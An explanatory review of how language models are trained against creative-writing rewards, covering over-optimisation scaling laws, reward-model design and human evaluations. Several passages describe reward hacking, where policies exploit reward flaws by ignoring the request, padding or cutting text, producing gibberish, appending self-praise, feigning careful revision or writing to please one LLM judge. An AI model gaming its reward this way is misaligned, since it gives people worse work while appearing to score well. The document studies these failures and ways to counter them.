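Votes are better for choosing among whole stories, where a twist or a joke can matter more than any single sentence. They are easy enough to collect by the tens of thousands, which helps because two stories can differ in many ways. The votes should include AI stories if the reward model will rank them.

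Finished books are the best source for voice, because a voice runs through a whole text and an editor can't add it by repairing phrases. A developer could combine all three sources by fine-tuning a policy on licensed books, using a reward model trained on votes to choose among its stories, and then using one trained on edits to choose among revisions of each paragraph. The developer would first need to test the edit-trained model on each author's own published prose, to make sure it doesn't penalise the voice the policy learned from the books.

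## Training a language model against a writing reward

Suppose a policy ends one scene in 1,000 with a portentous one-line paragraph, and the reward slightly overvalues such endings. Choosing the best of 20 drafts could raise their share to 2% at most. Training can raise it much further, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. If each update multiplied the odds of such an ending by 1.02, about 95% of scenes would end that way after 500 updates.

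Good habits can spread in the same way, so training might teach a policy to write the telling details that selection rarely finds. But the reward model must then stay accurate on prose quite unlike the drafts it was trained on.

### How far a policy can follow a reward

Gao and colleagues (2022) studied over-optimisation by measuring when true quality starts to fall. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and recorded the large one's scores for the results.

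They fitted a curve to each method, where R is the gain in true score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Each method has its own α, which reflects how much true quality the policy gains per unit of drift early on, and its own β, which reflects how fast that gain shrinks as the drift grows. Gao and colleagues attribute a lower α to random errors, which give some answers top scores by luck, and a higher β to errors on unfamiliar text. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the policy will keep lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

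With α at 1 and β at 0.25, best-of-20 gains 0.92. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples, and it would take about 24 million samples to lose all of it. Training can lose the whole gain much more easily. By the second formula, true quality peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. Without a drift penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a policy whose writing peaked at step 400 would be no better than the starting model by about step 1,100.

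Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller β, while a larger policy over-optimised about as much as a smaller one. A drift penalty had only the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the true score at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run should help more. If developers split a run into k equal stages and retrain the reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k, provided α and β stay the same.

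*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to their results, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the decline is better established than the exact formula.

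Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They proved, for a simplified model, that it can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all texts that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M texts and reveal nothing about the rest, and the best of 2M texts is only so much better than average. If every text is relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations and 200,000 allow up to 5.1. So 200 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 30%.

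Their results closely matched this slow growth in experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels, which is encouraging for writing, where judges often disagree. But the experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

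### What an edit-trained reward would probably do

Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning against WQRM, and no later study appears to have done so with WQRM or LAMP. Any account of how WQRM would fail as a training reward is therefore inference.

The policy's most serious failure would probably be to ignore the request. WQRM's input doesn't include the request, so the policy could get a high score by writing the same excellent paragraph for every user, though a drift penalty would slow this.

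The policy is also likely to learn to cut too much. LAMP's editors made more than twice as many deletions as insertions, and of the seven faults they marked, only lack of detail clearly calls for more words. A policy can avoid most of the others by writing short, plain sentences. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *POLARIS* when they trained a model with a reward that subtracted points for faults. Stories that were too short could get inflated scores because they had fewer sentences in which to go wrong, so the researchers had to scale down the reward for them.

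Most of LAMP's edits were replacements, however, and many of them added detail. WQRM also gave higher scores to AI text written from detailed instructions. A policy might therefore learn to combine plain sentences with conspicuous specifics:

> Martha locked the bakery at 6.40. She had eleven dollars and half a loaf of rye. The bus was late.

This is better than the "bittersweet symphony", and an editor might not change it. But WQRM scores one text at a time, so it can't detect that the policy now opens every story with a clock time and a sum of money.

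WQRM may also miss faults that its 2024 training drafts didn't have. LAMP's editors had no reason to correct gibberish or a closing note praising the story, both of which have appeared in reinforcement learning with other rewards. WQRM might happen to score such text low, but it wasn't trained to. New edits of the policy's own drafts, made during the run, could provide the missing examples.

LAMP's small size is another reason for caution. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the permitted KL divergence grow with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of compared texts that are relevant to the prompt. For 1,000 comparisons, this is 6.9 nats if every text is relevant and 2.3 if one in 100 is. Best-of-20 selection uses about 2.05 nats, which is within even the smaller limit, but a long training run might exceed both. The estimate is rough because the theory treats the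 quality of each text as independent of every other's, whereas an editor's dislike of one cliché is evidence about thousands of other paragraphs.

### Comparing drafts with their peers

Studies that trained policies against other writing rewards show which failures occur in practice. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba wanted to stop policies from writing too much and adding justifications of their own work to the end, so they trained a policy called Writing-Zero with their pairwise generative reward model.

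For each request, the policy writes a group of drafts, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary reference. The reward model compares every draft with the reference. A draft gets a reward of +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise. For 16 drafts, this takes about 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Because the reference comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves.

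If a random reference is unusually good or bad, or contains a trick that the reward model scores too highly, nearly every draft gets the same reward. The algorithm therefore discards groups in which too few or too many drafts beat the reference. In a group of 16, between 4 and 12 must beat it.

The researchers compared Writing-Zero with a policy they trained from the same starting model using a scalar reward. Explanations of how well the text met the request made up 22% of the scalar-trained policy's average response, but only 4% of Writing-Zero's. Some of the scalar-trained policy's responses became gibberish. It still scored higher on WritingBench, which uses an LLM judge, with 8.87 to Writing-Zero's 8.29. The company's own evaluation model, trained on human preferences, gave Writing-Zero the higher score, 3.84 to 2.83.

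Before policy training began, the scalar reward model had also scored higher, picking the preferred text in 64.7% of creative and cultural writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the generative model. As in Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges, accuracy on a fixed set of texts didn't predict which reward would train the better policy.

It's hard to say why Writing-Zero did better, because the two runs differed in both the reward model and the training algorithm. Two later studies separated these factors. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained small policies to write fiction, using the same list of criteria in two ways. A policy rewarded with absolute scores beat its starting model in 57.5% of comparisons, compared with 69.6% for one rewarded for beating its peers. GPT-5.2, which hadn't supplied the rewards, judged these comparisons.

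In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) kept the algorithm the same and changed the reward model. They trained a generative reward model for stories, partly on more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, and used random peers as references, as Jia and colleagues did. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a scalar reward model in 62.7% of comparisons.

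The generative reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, while the scalar model agreed on only 54.1%. So the result mainly shows that a reward somewhat better than guessing trains a better policy than one close to guessing. It doesn't show that written reasoning is necessary, since Fein and colleagues' scalar model, trained on many more pairs, reached 78% agreement with Reddit votes.

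### Adding checks to a quality score

A reward for quality can also make a policy worse at following instructions. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang et al., Tencent, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a slogan for sports equipment that had to start with X and have no more than 15 words. The paper's quality model gave 8.9 to a slogan that met both conditions and 9.0 to one that broke both.

Training a 32-billion-parameter model with the quality reward alone lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 83.36% to 80.41%. Its responses also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Training it only on whether a text met the requirements instead raised its score on a harder test of instructions from 74.78% to 83.94%, but lowered its writing score on WritingBench from 6.14 to 5.73.

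Averaging the two rewards helped, but a polished text that broke a rule could still earn an above-average reward. Liao and colleagues instead calculated a penalty for each group of drafts, just large enough to push every draft that broke a rule below the group's average. The penalty is

(n × v + n × γ − s) / (n − k),

where n is the number of drafts, k is the number that break a rule, v is the highest score among those k drafts, s is the sum of all the scores, and γ is the required distance below the average.

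Suppose a policy writes three ferryman scenes that score 8, 8 and 3, and the second leaves out the thermos. If γ is 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2, or 4, which lowers the second scene's score from 8 to 4 and the group's average to 5. Only the first scene is now above average, so the update makes only that scene more likely.

With this reward, the IFEval score rose from 83.36% to 86.65% and WritingBench from 6.14 to 7.93. The IFEval result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the WritingBench scores, and the same test rewarded Jia and colleagues' gibberish. During training, a language model checked whether each draft met the requirements, so the policy could have exploited that model's mistakes too.

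Treating any broken rule as a complete failure can also conflict with readers' judgement. In an example from the 2025 version of the paper, Liao and colleagues asked for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient that began and ended with specified sentences. The policy trained only on quality wrote a warm letter but omitted the required opening, and scored 3. The policy trained on the average of both rewards included both sentences but wrote a formulaic letter, and scored 2. In a group of only these two letters, the penalty would have favoured the lower-scoring letter.

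*R2-Write* (2026) describes a related safeguard for models that reason before writing. The policy earns an extra reward for spotting and fixing problems in its reasoning, but only if an LLM judge gives the final text a positive score. Without this condition, the policy could earn the extra reward by appearing to revise carefully and then producing a bad text.

### Changing the criteria during training

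A policy has less time to exploit a criterion if the reward keeps changing. Motwani and colleagues tested this with short fiction. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the judge. It compares every pair of drafts in a group of eight, and each draft's reward is its share of wins. At first the judge compares drafts on one criterion, such as whether the plot is clear. Another criterion is added every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. At step 350, for example, the fourth criterion has a weight of 1/2 and the earlier three have 1/6 each.

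The researchers trained several policies for 200 steps, each on one criterion. The policies kept getting better at their own criterion, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, so the researchers chose 100 steps. The decline is a small-scale case of over-optimisation, in which a policy that keeps improving its plots, for example, makes the rest of the story worse.

A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with changing criteria kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. By step 1,300, it beat its starting model in about 75% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2. A policy trained with absolute scores on a fixed list of criteria levelled off at 55–65% within a few hundred steps. Its writing also became more repetitive, and some of its stories contained stray words in other languages.

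Much of the improvement seems to have come from comparing drafts rather than changing the criteria. Peer comparisons with a fixed list of criteria reached 69.6%, while the full method reached 73.9% in the same test. On another fiction test, the fixed list did slightly better, at 82.0 against 80.9. The order of the criteria didn't matter much, since three random orders reached between 73.9% and 81.0%. The full method's clearest benefit was variety. It kept 93% of the policy's original entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, while the fixed list with absolute scores kept 73%.

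The full method also beat the starting model in comparisons judged by other LLMs, but the margin varied by judge. On a third test, its policy won 69.3% of the comparisons judged by GPT-5.2 and 59.2% of those judged by Claude Opus 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored the stories individually, the trained policy did slightly worse than the starting model, at 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8.

### Adding human stories to the group

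All the drafts in a group usually come from the policy, so they can become too similar to receive clearly different rewards. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore added a published story to each group. They bought 100 anthologies and had a language model write a prompt for each of 1,388 stories. Their 9-billion-parameter policy wrote five stories per prompt, and the human story became the sixth.

The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored all six. The algorithm calculated the average and standard deviation from the policy's five stories only, then gave the human story an advantage of

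0.4 × (human story's reward − average) / standard deviation.

If the policy's stories average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a human story that scores 0.6 is three standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by a weight of 0.4 gives it an advantage of 1.2, and the update makes the policy more likely to write as the human author did. The weight rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps so that the human stories didn't dominate the start of training.

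The judge's rubric listed six positive qualities, such as voice and depth of character, and ten kinds of fault. The researchers added overwrought language to the faults after models trained towards the positive qualities began to write purple prose. An edit-trained reward like WQRM would probably have discouraged this habit, because LAMP's editors cut so much purple prose.

The training stories were no longer than 4,000 words, but the policy largely maintained its writing quality and followed length instructions when asked for up to 12,000 words. This is good evidence that it learned more than a few surface tricks, though LLM judges assessed the quality. The whole run cost less than $500.

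In one ranking, the trained policy scored 1419, above the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1387 and not far below the human stories at 1464. Gemini 3 Flash both supplied the training rewards and judged this ranking, so the policy may have scored well partly by learning to write what that judge scores highly. The same judge also ranked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human authors, which is another reason to doubt its judgments of quality.

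### What human readers preferred

People compared some of the trained policies' texts directly:

| Trained policy | Compared with | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Its starting model | 47 better, 106 equal, 13 worse |
| Jia and colleagues | A policy trained with a scalar reward | 28 better, 120 equal, 18 worse |
| Liao and colleagues | A policy trained on quality alone | Won 45.5% |
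| Liao and colleagues | A policy trained on the average of both rewards | Won 33.5% |
| Motwani and colleagues | Its starting model | Won 70.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Its starting model | Won 72.4%, lost 17.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Won 59.1%, lost 25.4% |

These results leave little doubt that training against a writing reward can improve on the starting model. It's less clear which reward or method works best. In their human test, Jia and colleagues evaluated Writing-R1, which started from a more developed model than Writing-Zero did. Writing-R1 led the scalar-trained policy 28 to 18, but chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five.

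The abstract of Liao and colleagues' paper gives a 72.75% win rate with experts, much higher than the figures in the body. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract's figure would fit the 45.5% in the table if all the remaining comparisons with the quality-only policy were ties and each tie counted as half a win. Either way, the experts often had no preference between the two policies.

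Motwani and colleagues report the most convincing agreement between judges. Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons, and all three agreed on 70.8% of them. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed about 80% of the time on average, compared with roughly 60% for the LAMP writers. The difference between the stories must have been fairly obvious, and a difference that large is easier to achieve when the starting model is small. The annotators didn't compare the method with a version that uses a fixed list of criteria, so the evidence that changing the criteria helps comes only from LLM judges.

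The reward only partly explains why Li and colleagues' model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 72-billion-parameter model had been trained on an extra 30 billion tokens of story-related text, and each request included the characters, the earlier plot and an outline. The comparison with the starting model better measures what the reward added, because both models had those advantages.

Rajendhran and colleagues also ran a blinded test, in which people clearly preferred the trained policy to its starting model and found it about equal to a model three times its size. In their comments, participants most often praised the atmosphere, voice and scenes in the trained policy's writing. The table doesn't compare any policy's writing with a professional writer's, so it shows progress between models but not how good the writing is.

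### What companies disclose about their writing rewards

Liao and colleagues at Tencent trained the quality model for their reward on 200,000 pairs of texts. People chose the better text in each pair based on its quality, style, faithfulness to the request and overall experience. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba started with about 200,000 pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They then used an older scalar reward model to select about 10,000 of the writing pairs, favouring those in which it scored the preferred text well above the other. The new reward model may therefore have inherited some of the older model's preferences.

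Li and colleagues, also at Alibaba, combined the screenwriters' choices with pairs on which several language models agreed. They describe the screenwriters' labels as the starting point in the main text, but write in an appendix that the preference data came from machine annotations, so it's unclear how much professional taste shaped the reward.

DeepSeek's account of R1's preference rewards and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's user ratings are less relevant here, because neither reward was specifically for writing.

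The teams at Alibaba and Tencent built their quality rewards from choices between whole texts, not from edits. Much of their data is private, so outsiders can't check whose taste the labels reflect. Their papers describe research runs, so they don't show which rewards the companies use for the chatbots they release.
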